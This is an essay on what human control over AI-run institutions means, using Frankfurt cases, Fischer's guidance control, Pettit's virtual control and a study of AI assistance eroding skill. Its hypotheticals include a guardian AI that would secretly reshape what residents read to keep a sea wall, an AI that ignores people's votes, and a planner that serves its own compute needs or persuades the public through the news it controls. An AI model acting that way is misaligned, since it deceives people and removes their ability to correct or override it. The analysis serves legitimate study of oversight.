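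The incentives are like those of the data centres on the river, where no owner controlled the total. Here we can also see that a lack of influence isn't the problem, because every AI does what its owner asks and every difference between the possible outcomes comes from an owner's choice. On any sensible measure, humans have 100 per cent of the influence and the machines have none, yet each owner would have given up almost 7 a year to avoid the result. Ingham's worry doesn't explain the result either, because even though the owners don't take it, there is a direction that all five would accept.

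More capable AI could bring this about while remaining just as obedient. Suppose expanding brings in only 1, which is less than it costs an owner, so nobody expands and each owner gets 10. If better AI raises the gain to 3, expanding becomes worthwhile for every owner, but when they all expand, each ends up 7 poorer.

A small change in the rules would let the owners steer the outcome. If a regulator fined owners 2 for expanding, each would get 1 less by expanding than by holding back. All five would hold back and get 10 each, and nobody would pay the fine. The owners have the same choices and the same faithful AIs in both versions, but the second adds an institution that gives their influence a direction, much as in Pettit's middle position.

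Owners who face the same choice every year might avoid the bad outcome even without a regulator. Each could hold back as long as all the others do, and expand permanently once anyone else expands. An owner who expands first then gets 11 for one year and 3 every year after that, instead of 10 every year. That is worse for anyone who values each year's income at more than an eighth of the previous year's. However, the threat of retaliation works only if the owners can see who has expanded and have time to respond, and it fails if one early expansion can capture the market permanently. If every owner expects the others to expand, expanding is still each owner's best choice.

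A group can also get better at steering the outcome while its share of influence falls. Suppose two of the five firms pass to AI systems that have aims of their own and always expand. The three remaining human owners sign a treaty, backed by fines, and don't expand. Each of them gets 10 − 4 = 6, twice what each owner got when all five firms were human-owned and expanded. Five human owners with a treaty would have had 10 each, so the example doesn't support handing firms to AI systems. But a falling human share is not, by itself, evidence that humans are steering less, and a constant share is not evidence that they are steering at all.

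### Whether there was ever any steering to lose

Perhaps humanity, like the five owners, has never steered the outcome, in which case AI could not take that ability away. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *No One Rules The World* that new technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, regardless of what everyone else thought. Hanson writes that mostly "no one has been driving the tech train." In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel looks back over ten thousand years and points out that nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex or that slavery would become common.

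Assadi explains how farming could have spread without anyone choosing it for humanity. It fed more people from the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers for territory. The losers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have refused the change if asked. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

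The engineer Edward Lee makes a similar case about software in *Are We Losing Control?*, concluding, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He draws on the French philosopher Alain's remark about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy each boat from an earlier one, and nobody copies the boats that sink, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee thinks engineers have about as much say over where software goes as those builders have over the design of their boats.

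As an argument about AI, this runs as follows:

1. Humanity has never controlled its future.
2. Nobody can lose what they never had.
3. So AI cannot make humanity lose control of its future.

If "control" means choosing the broad course of civilisation over thousands of years, the first premise is plausible and the conclusion follows, but the conclusion doesn't address most of what people fear. Garfinkel wants to drop the phrase "losing control of our future" and offers more precise worries instead. Even the most powerful people might come to have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take control for the first time. Garfinkel gives the example of the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. They may have no less control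 over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less control over their own lives.

The first premise is also false for many particular outcomes. Chin and colleagues count the ozone agreement as a success for human control, though they treat the build-up of nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma that raised the risk for every side. Assadi adds cases in which societies seem to have resisted competitive pressure. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. These are still choices, even though readers may think some of them foolish. Even Lee accepts that gentle nudges can redirect a supertanker.

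People who only partly steer an outcome can still lose the influence they have. Suppose a treaty among the five owners has only ever bound three of them. Those three hold back and get 6 each, while the other two expand and get 9 each. The owners have never steered the whole outcome, which would have meant 10 each. If the treaty collapses, all five expand and get only 3 each, so losing partial control hurts them even though they never had full control.

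People's current ability to steer outcomes appears to be recent and could be temporary. Wiblin, introducing the interview with Duvenaud, notes that ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history, and that liberal democracy appeared only around the time of the Industrial Revolution. In the interview, Duvenaud asks how kings who once owned everything and had absolute power became figureheads with little freedom to act. Assadi suggests that competitive pressure may be weaker today because incomes are far above subsistence, and because technology changes too fast for the most competitive institutions of one era to displace all the others. If growth and technological change eventually slowed, both of these protections might disappear. These points count against assuming that popular control will last by default, though they don't prove that it will shrink.

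Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* examines a further argument from Hanson. Hanson argues that human values have changed enormously over time, more through competition, accident and economic change than through anybody's reflection, and would keep changing without AI. He therefore asks why people fear the values of future AIs so much more than those of future humans. Carlsmith doubts that the ancient Greeks would, on reflection, be as horrified by today's values as Hanson supposes. But even if Hanson were right about the history, Carlsmith replies, people who care about the future would have a reason to want more control over it. Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort with that conclusion, since it could justify attempts to dictate the values of people who do not yet exist.

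Hanson has also come to favour more steering. *The End of Culture* proposes replacing the accidental variation and selection of cultures with deliberate steering, which would require a better understanding of how cultures change, more competent governments and different values. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes deliberate steering as farsighted effort on behalf of large-scale preferences, and suggests that if it ever gained enough influence, it might keep that influence indefinitely. If so, a civilisation that has never steered could still lose a valuable chance to start. A reader who replied to Garfinkel similarly argues that misaligned AI could deprive humanity of the potential to control its future, even if humanity has never had actual control.

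That chance depends on whether anything can restrain competition. Assadi says a world government could, as could strong coordination among states or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a society ignore its rivals and live as it liked. If competition is certain to decide the future without any of these, the probability that it does so is at least the probability that all three fail to appear. Assadi gives no probabilities, but someone who gave each a 50 per cent chance of appearing if the others did not would have to accept at least a one in eight chance that competition decides the future. To bring that minimum below 1 per cent, they would need to give each a chance of nearly 79 per cent.

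Assadi thinks advanced AI could help with coordination, because AI systems that never age or change their goals could hold a civilisation to a decision indefinitely. Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of humans had once decided what goals to give the AIs. In the country of 100 adults, a deal among the five owners would be enough, even if the other 95 had no part in it.

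## Deciding in fact and being able to decide otherwise

Suppose the five owners strike a deal of the kind Assadi describes, and AI systems then permanently enforce it on everyone. People made the decision, but afterwards nobody can change it, including the owners. Whether humans control such a country depends on whether control means making decisions or being able to change them.

Exercised control means that people make the decisions themselves, while counterfactual control means that they could change what happens if they wanted to, whether or not they ever do. The owners exercised control when they made the deal, but they lost counterfactual control over everything it covers once the AIs began to enforce it.

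People can also have counterfactual control without exercising it. Suppose Gus, one of the owners, leaves an AI to run the firm. It sets prices, signs contracts and hires people, and Gus has given it no instructions for six years because the results have been fine. But if Gus told it to stop selling software to the army, it would stop the same day. An observer would have seen the same events over those six years if Gus had lost the password in the first week and could no longer instruct the AI.

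Counting who makes the decisions therefore measures only exercised control. If AIs make 99 per cent of a government's decisions, its ministers may be able to reverse all of them or none. To find out, we would need to know what happens when a minister objects.

### Deciding under a guardian

The opposite case, in which people decide but could not have decided otherwise, comes from a debate about moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* states the principle at issue as the claim that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Until about fifty years ago, philosophers who disagreed about whether responsibility is compatible with determinism usually accepted this principle.

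Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but prefers not to intervene unless he has to, so he watches Jones make up his mind. If Jones were about to choose something else, Black would use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain to make him do what Black wanted. To explain how Black could know in time, Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Although Jones could not have done otherwise, Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse him for that reason, because Black played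 no part in what he did.

A guardian AI could take Black's place. Suppose the adults of a town debate whether to keep their sea wall and vote 700 to 300 to keep it. The AI that looks after the town also aims to keep the wall. It stayed out of the debate, but if opinion had turned against the wall, it would have changed what residents read until most of them supported keeping it. The residents made the decision themselves and for their own reasons, so they had exercised control but not counterfactual control, because the wall would have stayed whatever they had been inclined to choose.

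*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* presents a common reply to Frankfurt, the "flicker of freedom" response. Black's plan depends on some early sign, such as a moment of hesitation, and Jones could have given a different sign, so he keeps a thin alternative. That alternative may matter for responsibility, but it gives little control over the outcome. If the residents had begun to lean toward demolition, the wall would still be standing. The flicker might still help them learn that they were not in charge, because they might notice if the AI had to step in.

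A guardian AI could keep the wall standing without reading minds, by letting the residents vote for demolition and then never sending the machines. The residents could then have decided otherwise, but their decision would have had no effect. Counterfactual control requires that people can decide differently and that a different decision would change the result. A promise that "humans make the final decision" may guarantee the residents a vote without guaranteeing that the wall comes down if they vote for demolition.

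### Guidance control and regulative control

Jones does seem to control what he does in some sense, even with Black watching. Fischer (1997) explains that sense with two cars in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*. In each case, the driver wants to turn right and steers the car to the right. The first car works normally, so its driver could have gone left instead. The second has a hidden steering fault that would have sent it right along exactly the same path if the driver had tried to go another way. The driver never tries, so the fault never comes into play.

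Fischer holds that the driver has guidance control in both cars, because the driver actually steers. The driver also has regulative control, which is the power to guide the car somewhere else, only in the ordinary car. He adds that the driver would likewise have only guidance control in a driving-school car with dual controls, if the instructor would have taken over at the first sign of a left turn. The instructor closely resembles the guardian AI.

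Fischer and Ravizza (1998) ask in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* whether people without alternatives would differ in any relevant way from "mere brutes or fancy machines". Fischer answers that they can differ, because moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

On Fischer's account, guidance control requires that an action come from the agent's own way of deciding, which he calls a mechanism, and that this mechanism respond to reasons. We can check whether it does by keeping the mechanism and the laws of nature fixed and changing the reasons. If the mechanism is strongly responsive, the agent would act differently whenever there was sufficient reason to. Weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the agent has sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason. Fischer requires something in between, in that the agent must recognise reasons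 in a minimally coherent pattern but need not always act on them.

Suppose a housing officer signs whatever an AI recommends, approving 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. The officer would approve even an absurd recommendation without noticing, such as evicting a tenant for paying rent early. If the officer would never notice a reason against an eviction, the officer doesn't have even guidance control over who loses their home. Exercised control should therefore require more than a human signature.

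Guidance control is less useful for questions about the future. To test whether someone guided an outcome, Fischer asks what would have happened if they had acted differently and every standby cause had stayed inactive. This excludes the hidden fault, the instructor and Black. That is reasonable for deciding whether to blame the driver for where the car went, but a passenger who wants to know whether the car can still turn left needs to know about the fault. A forecast that humans will remain in control is closer to what the passenger wants to know.

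### Virtual control

People who rely on others rarely want to supervise them all the time. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, describes how they can still have control if they leave an arrangement alone only because it gives them what they prefer, and would review and change it if it stopped doing so. Pettit calls this virtual control, and Gus has it over the firm. Pettit also applies the idea to the economist Amartya Sen's example of police preventing street crime. Citizens who never direct a patrol can still control what the police do, provided that the police would have to change their ways if they stopped answering to the public's wish not to be mugged.

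Virtual control can also work against the people an arrangement serves. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, imagines someone who may walk through any of several open doors, while a doorkeeper stands by who could shut any of them at will. The doorkeeper has virtual, or standby, control over that person without ever touching a door. The guardian AI has the same kind of control over the town with the sea wall. If both the residents and the AI are content to leave things alone, we can't tell who has control by watching them, because that depends on who would prevail if they disagreed.

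Pettit's *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009) separates the distinction between active and virtual control from the question of whether people act directly or through others. A client who phones the architect every morning has active control of the work, even though the client acts through someone else. A driver on a familiar road acts directly but has virtual control, because the driver thinks about the steering only when something looks wrong.

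Pettit sets two conditions for saying that a person's preference controls what happens. One is independence of content, which requires that someone who prefers A and gets A would have got B if they had preferred B. Without this condition, prisoners could set themselves free just by learning to like prison.

The other condition is independence of favour, meaning that the outcome would still follow the person's preference if a more powerful party withdrew its goodwill. Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on food, teachers and foreign hospital care for his poor subjects. They may refuse any of this, so their preferences can pass the test of content. But they have these choices only because he chooses to provide them, and nothing binds him to continue. Pettit considers this a defect however likely the ruler is to continue, and a worse one if people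 can keep the benefits coming by flattering him and his family.

A benevolent AI that nobody can overrule puts people in much the same position. Suppose it supplies a country's food, housing and medicine, and everyone is satisfied. If it provides only healthy meals, people who like healthy meals get what they want, but they could not have got anything else if they had wanted it, so their preferences fail the test of content. If it instead grants every request about food, housing and medicine, including requests to be left alone, their preferences pass that test for those goods. They still fail the test of favour, because people get what they ask for only as long as the AI is willing.

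To pass the test of favour, people would need something that holds the AI to their wishes. Pettit lists three ways citizens can hold a democratic government to their wishes without making the decisions themselves. Officials may fear the public's reaction, activists may press the case of people like themselves, and rules may expose officials to the harsh effects of their own laws. None of these would work easily on an AI that needs nothing from people. It has no election to lose, does not live under the housing policy it sets, and can ignore a campaign unless the campaigners have some way to replace it.

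Someone might object that an AI differs from a ruler because engineers could build it never to stop caring what people want. Asking what would happen if it withdrew its goodwill might then be like asking what would happen if a bridge withdrew its support. The objection has some force, since people cross bridges without feeling at anyone's mercy. But the engineers would have to know that the AI's motives were permanent, and nobody could keep the access needed to retrain it, since anyone with that access would be a new doorkeeper. Even then, people who came to want a different AI could not have one, so the arrangement would fail the test of content on that question.

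Pettit accepts that both kinds of independence come in degrees, and that it takes judgement to say how much dependence is too much. A country that would need ten years to replace its AI depends more on the AI's favour than one that could replace it within a week, and less than one that could never replace it.

### Five owners who could each stop

Pettit's tests are simplest to apply to one person's preference. With several people, each can have full control over their own part even though what they jointly want has no effect. In the earlier example, an owner gained 3 by expanding, and each expansion lowered every owner's payoff by 2. If we replace the 2 with c, expanding changes an owner's payoff by 3 − c whatever the others do, so each owner expands if c is below 3 and holds back if it is above 3.

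The best choice for the group changes at a much lower value of c. If all five hold back, each gets 10. If all five expand, each gets 13 − 5c. So they are all better off holding back when c exceeds 0.6.

| Cost c | Each gets if all expand | Each gets if all hold back | What they jointly prefer | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 10 | expansion | all expand |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | restraint | all expand |
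| 2 | 3 | 10 | restraint | all expand |
| 2.9 | −1.5 | 10 | restraint | all expand |
| 3.1 | −2.5 | 10 | restraint | all hold back |

As c rises from 0.5 to 2.9, the owners' joint preference reverses but their behaviour doesn't change. At c = 2.9, each owner is losing money and would be 11.5 better off if all five stopped. The outcome fails the test of content for the group. Each owner could still halt their own firm with a single instruction, but the other four firms would continue to expand.

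The owners lack counterfactual control over the expansion, even though it would stop if all five gave the instruction. Counterfactual control is about what would happen if people wanted something different, and these owners already want the expansion to stop but have no way of acting on that shared wish. They would have one if they could vote each year on whether to impose a fine of 3 on any firm that expands. When c was below 0.6, they would vote against the fine and all expand. When it was higher, they would vote for the fine, and expanding would then leave an owner worse off by c than holding back. The outcome would follow what they jointly wanted at every value of c.

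The size of the gap depends on the number of owners. When c exceeds 3/n, n owners jointly prefer restraint, but each still expands unless c exceeds 3. For 100 owners, the lower threshold is 0.03. For a single owner, both thresholds are 3 and the gap disappears, but only because one person decides for everyone.

### How remote a possibility can be

Claims that people "could" change course also differ in how many conditions would have to be met first. Suppose a city has handed its water supply to an AI system. The council may have a legal right to take it back. It may also have the practical ability, which requires engineers who know the pumps and valves, and equipment that responds to their controls. Or it may be able to take the supply back with disruption that residents could bear, such as a week of low pressure rather than three months without running water.

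A legal right on its own gives the council very little. Pettit holds that people are not even candidates for freedom in a choice if some of its options are beyond their capacity, so freedom in his sense must be real as well as formal. If the last engineer who understood the pumps has retired, the council cannot exercise its right to take over.

It is harder to say whether people can decide otherwise when doing so would have serious consequences for them. Before Frankfurt introduced Black, his example had someone threaten Jones with a penalty so harsh that any reasonable person would give in. An objector could say that Jones can still do otherwise, because he can defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt changed the example rather than try to settle whether that counts as being able to do otherwise.

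Pettit argues that attaching a penalty to an option replaces it with a different option, as long as the person cares about the penalty. On this view, if the council can take over only by leaving the city without water for three months, it has the option of taking over and going without water, but not the option of simply taking over. Pettit is writing about penalties that one agent can impose on another, and nobody may have caused the water shortage. But the source of the shortage makes little difference to what the council could change.

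Cost also determines how bad things must get before anyone acts. If taking the supply back would cost each household 500 dollars, the service could get worse by 499 dollars' worth without giving any household a reason to support a takeover. The residents would have counterfactual control only over large failures. They could be unhappy with the outcome for years and it would not change, as with the owners when c is between 0.6 and 3.

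Another problem is that people may be able to intervene only in unlikely circumstances. Fischer's weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the agent would act differently, so almost any arrangement would pass. The council would pass, for example, because it could take over if a retired engineer happened to be visiting and still had the manuals. A more useful standard would be whether outcomes follow the changes of mind that people are fairly likely to have, in conditions they are fairly likely to face. Chin and colleagues also treat control as ongoing, since people must be able to keep setting and resetting their goals. The five owners who made a permanent deal don't meet this condition, because they can never reset the goal they set.

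### Whether an unused ability lasts

An ability that nobody uses can disappear without anyone noticing. Fischer discusses a case from the philosopher Alison McIntyre in which a forest ranger decides not to light a backfire to stop an approaching fire. The ranger believes that the petrol in the truck and the matches in the kitchen would be enough to light one, but the tank has leaked and the matches are in a puddle. The ranger could not have stopped the fire, and would have found this out only by trying. People who leave a task to AI for years may be just as wrong about their own skills.

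Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens over a much shorter period. They recruited 354 people in the United States through an online platform and gave each person 15 fraction problems. They randomly assigned 191 participants to have an AI assistant, GPT-5, for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. The other 163 participants worked alone throughout. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem.

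On the last three problems, the people who had lost the assistant solved 57 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who never had one. They also skipped more problems, 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

Some of that difference may come from which participants Liu and colleagues counted. They left out people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only six of the 191 with the assistant, probably because people who were bad at fractions could get right answers from the assistant. The group that lost the assistant may therefore have been worse at fractions to begin with.

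Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and ran a second trial with 667 people to remove it. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and this time the researchers used those results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the group without AI a panel of worked solutions that vanished when the assistant did, in case losing something from the screen was itself distracting. People who had lost the assistant solved 71 per cent of the problems and the others solved 77 per cent, a gap of 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first trial. The gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping, 10 per cent against 7, was not. In a third trial, which tested 201 people on reading comprehension, those who had lost the assistant got 76 per cent of the questions right and skipped 8 per cent, while the others got 89 per cent right and skipped 1 per cent.

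How people used the assistant may matter. In the second trial, 61 per cent of the people who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. These groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have differed from the others in another way.

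The trials are good evidence that a few minutes of help can reduce what people do on their own immediately afterwards, but much weaker evidence that skills decline over years. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether daily use would make it larger. The people who worked alone also got more practice before the final problems, so part of the gap may be practice the others missed rather than ability they lost. For a city's water engineers, missed practice could be the bigger problem in the long run, because trainees who have never run the pumps have not learned the skill in the first place.

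Liu and colleagues also cite research on longer use. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version designed to act more like a tutor partly prevented the harm. An observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies is more relevant to professional skills. It raised the possibility that doctors lose skill after working with AI, but its design can't establish that the AI was the cause.

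The skipped problems matter for control even if people keep their skills. Chin and colleagues count giving up at the first failed goal as one way to lose the ability to change one's goals. Engineers who could run the water supply but expect to fail are unlikely to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI might have this effect because working alone may feel slower and harder than before once people get used to answers in seconds, and because people who never work alone don't find out what they can do.

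A city could check whether its engineers can still take over by having them run the water supply by hand for a day every few months. This would keep them in practice and reveal faults in the manual backup before an emergency did. It would be weaker evidence that the city could take control without the AI's cooperation, because an AI that hands over the pumps for a scheduled day might not hand them over permanently.

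## Getting what people want and being the ones who decide it

Outcome satisfaction is a match between what happens and what people want, whatever causes the match. If an AI runs a city's water pumps well, the residents may be happy with their water whether or not the engineers could still take over. Outcome satisfaction is easy to mistake for control because people who control something usually steer it toward results they like, but people can also like results they had no part in producing.

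### Four ways to get what one wants

Suppose the residents of a village want the street lights off after midnight so they can see the stars. The lights do go off, and there are at least four possible explanations.

| | Why the lights go off | If residents come to want them on |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | A faulty timer cuts the power | They still go off |
| Gift | An official thinks dark nights are good for people | The official decides |
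| Decisive preference | The power company has to do what most residents want | They stay on |
| Authorship | The residents debated the question and chose dark nights | The residents can reopen the question |

The explanations can be ranked by how much the people themselves caused the outcome. This ranking doesn't measure how good the outcome is, since a village meeting can make a foolish choice and a faulty timer can give everyone a lovely view.

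Decisive preference and authorship are the hardest to tell apart. Authorship requires people to set the goals themselves, but the company might correctly learn what residents want from a quick poll or old complaints, even if no resident has ever considered what the village's nights should be like.

The idea of decisive preference comes from a debate about liberty. The economist Amartya Sen asked when a person is decisive about something in their own personal sphere. On a narrow reading they have to make the choice themselves, but on a broader one it is enough that things go as they would have chosen, which Sen called indirect liberty. In Sen's example, which Pettit discusses, doctors avoid giving an unconscious patient a treatment the patient would not have wanted, even though they think avoiding it makes recovery less likely. Sen believed that the doctors serve the patient's liberty. "To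 see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate," he wrote, using "control" to mean direct choice.

The doctors' doubts about recovery matter because they show that the doctors are following the patient's wish against their own medical judgement. If they had thought the treatment useless, they would have withheld it anyway, and the wish might have had nothing to do with it. Pettit counts a preference as decisive only if it is satisfied because it is that person's preference. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had accused Sen of finding indirect liberty in cases where people merely happened to get what they wanted. Pettit's requirement excludes those cases, though he doesn't try to defend Sen against the charge.

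The political philosopher Brian Barry drew a related distinction in 1980, when he asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Powerful people can get a result against opposition. Barry split a person's chance of success into luck, the chance of getting the result without trying, and decisiveness, the amount that trying adds to that chance. Suppose Ida wants the council to build a bridge. Her chance of getting it is 90 per cent if she stays at home and 92 per cent if she campaigns. Jon wants a tunnel, and campaigning raises his chance from 10 per cent to 60 per cent. Ida is more likely to get her way, but her decisiveness is 2 percentage points and Jon's is 50.

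Barry's sum would count the unconscious patient as lucky, because the patient gets the preferred care without any effort. So it doesn't distinguish people whose preferences decide the outcome from people who get what they want by luck or as a gift. To distinguish them, we have to vary what people want rather than how hard they try. Here, that means asking whether the doctors would have given the treatment to a patient who wanted it.

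### An AI that does what people would have chosen

An AI that always did what people would have chosen could belong on any of the three lower steps, depending on why it did so. If its aims happened to match theirs, they would be lucky. If its developer had told it to please people and could tell it to stop, they would be receiving a gift from the developer. If people could hold the AI to their wishes, so that it passed Pettit's tests of content and favour, their preferences would be decisive.

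Pettit describes several ways of acting under the control of someone else's preference, and an AI could use any of them. It could follow what people tell it now or told it earlier. It could guess what they want, knowing that they will dismiss it if it guesses badly. Or it could serve someone whose tastes are similar to theirs, as long as the people it stands in for accept this only because it gets them what they want. None of these requires anyone to be making choices when the AI acts.

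Giving people what they would have chosen doesn't make them the ones who decided it, partly because there may be no fixed answer to what they would have chosen. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has money for a hospital or a university. Four hundred residents would choose the hospital however anyone put the question, and 400 would choose the university. The other 200 have never thought about it and would choose whichever they heard about first, so the option that opened the debate would win by 600 votes to 400. An AI could build either one and truthfully report that the town would have voted for it.

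Pettit assumes that what someone would have chosen reflects a disposition they already have. That is plausible for a patient who has refused a treatment for years, but much less so for the 200 residents, whose preference would form during the debate. Anyone who replaces that debate with a prediction therefore also decides which possible debate to predict.

### A planner that keeps everyone content

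In the country of 100 adults, the five owners all expand when left to themselves, and each gets 3 a year. If an AI planner takes charge and blocks every expansion, each owner gets 10, the power grid stops failing, and all 100 adults are content.

Some years later, new power stations cut what each expansion costs every owner from 2 to 0.5. Each owner would now get 10.5 if all five firms expanded, and the other 95 adults expect lower prices. All 100 people now prefer expansion, but the planner still blocks it.

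The number of satisfied adults has fallen from 100 to none without any change in the planner's policy. This suggests that what people wanted was never the reason for restraint, even when everybody liked the policy. But the planner might have followed people's wishes at first and later stopped. Ruling that out would require knowing how it made its decisions in the years when everybody was satisfied.

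One possible planner always blocks expansion, perhaps because it needs the electricity for its own computers. A second does whatever gives people the highest income, and a third does what people want. The last column of the table adds a case in which expansion still costs 2, but people want it out of national pride, knowing it will make them poorer.

| Planner | Cost 2, people want restraint | Cost 0.5, people want expansion | Cost 2, people want expansion |
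|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | restraint | restraint | restraint |
| Maximises income | restraint | expansion | restraint |
| Follows wishes | restraint | expansion | expansion |

People get what they want from the first planner by luck and from the second as a gift. With the third, their preferences are decisive, provided that they can hold it to their wishes. But in the years when people want restraint, all three planners do the same thing, so people couldn't tell which one they have from a survey or a record of its decisions in those years. The change in cost distinguishes only the first planner from the other two. To tell the second from the third, people would have to want something that is bad for their incomes.

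The case is an argument against treating contentment as evidence of control, not against having a planner. During the good years, each owner is 7 better off than under the owners' own decisions, whichever planner is in charge.

If the planner that follows people's wishes infers them from what people buy and what they write to one another, the people still don't decide the policy. To decide it, the 100 adults would have to take up the question themselves, for instance by voting each year on whether to fine firms that expand. If they disagreed, they would also need a rule for combining their views. If a planner were in charge, it would choose that rule too.

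### Public opinion and policy in the United States

Political scientists have tried to measure whether a real public gets what it wants because it wants it. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 in which pollsters asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. Gilens and a team of assistants had checked whether the federal government made each change within four years.

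For every question, they estimated support among people with the median income, whom they treated as average citizens, and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they used as a stand-in for economic elites. Household income at the 90th percentile was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They also compared how many powerful interest groups stood on each side, giving half weight to groups that were only somewhat in favour or against.

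They first tested how well each group's preferences predicted policy when considered alone, and then put all three into one statistical model.

| Preferences of | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A higher coefficient means that a group's support is associated with a larger rise in the chance of a policy change. Average citizens seem to have plenty of influence when considered alone, but their coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero once the model accounts for the other two groups. The model predicts that a proposal has about an 18 per cent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people support it and 45 per cent when four in five do. The chance stays at about 30 per cent whether hardly any or almost all average citizens support it.

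Gilens and Page's explanation is that average and affluent Americans often want the same things. If two groups agree on 90 of 100 proposals and the government listens only to the richer one, the other still gets what it wants 90 times. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". In Barry's terms, average citizens would have a lot of luck and almost no decisiveness.

Critics have challenged both Gilens and Page's descriptive claims and their statistics. Bashir (2015) found 185 cases in which average and affluent citizens were on opposite sides, and average citizens got the outcome they preferred in 47 per cent of them. That is hard to reconcile with Gilens and Page's statement that citizens "generally lose" such disagreements. But it is weaker evidence that average citizens influenced policy, because they more often preferred the status quo in these cases, and most proposed changes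 fail regardless of who opposes them. Average citizens could therefore have got what they wanted in many of these cases without affecting the result.

Bashir also tested the method on simulated data in which average citizens had a substantial coefficient of about 0.4. In more than 20 per cent of trials, the method wrongly estimated it as close to zero. Gilens replied that Bashir's program had thrown away about 95 per cent of the simulated datasets, leaving an unrepresentative remainder, and had shrunk the coefficients by turning the outcomes into a simple yes or no. Without those two steps, he reported, the error occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. If he is right, the simulation gives little reason to distrust the method, provided the survey data are sound.

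The opinions of average and affluent people in those data come from the same polls, so a badly worded question can distort both in the same direction. Gilens and Page therefore had to estimate how much of the similarity between the groups came from shared errors. A more recent paper, Enns's *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (2026), argues that their estimate is almost certainly too high and that their results are sensitive to it.

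Enns mainly criticizes a different method, which Gilens used in earlier work and which considers only policies on which rich and poor differ by more than 10 percentage points. Enns simulated a government that responded equally to both groups, with a true coefficient of 0.164 for each. The method estimated coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich. Enns could correct this distortion, but when he simulated a government that followed only one group, the corrected method made it appear to respond to both. He concludes that the data cannot show whether policy responds to a particular income group or ignores it. Before any correction for error, the preferences of average and affluent citizens have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match.

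Enns finds that policy follows overall public opinion about as closely as it follows interest groups. But the public includes the affluent, and a government that listened only to them could produce much the same result. He also doubts that people at the 90th percentile of income can stand in for the very rich, since two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could have a family income at that level.

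Gilens and Enns had already disagreed about how much it matters that policy matches public opinion. Enns argued in 2015 that people in the economic middle don't rebel at the ballot box because policy usually corresponds with what they want. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that getting the policies you want is different from influencing them. Both could be right, because people may have little reason to rebel while policy happens to match what they want, even if they have no influence over it.

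So it remains unsettled whether average Americans have almost no influence of their own. It would also be hard to tell whether people had any influence of their own over an AI's decisions, and harder still if alignment succeeded. If a planner and the public disagree on 40 of 100 decisions, there are 40 chances to see whose view prevails. With only two disagreements, people will be much happier but will know much less about whether their wishes make any difference.

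### Preferences shaped by the system that serves them

When people begin to want expansion, a planner that follows their wishes can keep them satisfied by allowing it or by persuading them to want restraint again. Persuasion may be easier if the planner also runs the news. Suppose it persuades all 100 adults within a month. Policy still follows what they want, and would have changed if they had kept wanting expansion, but the planner chose what they now want.

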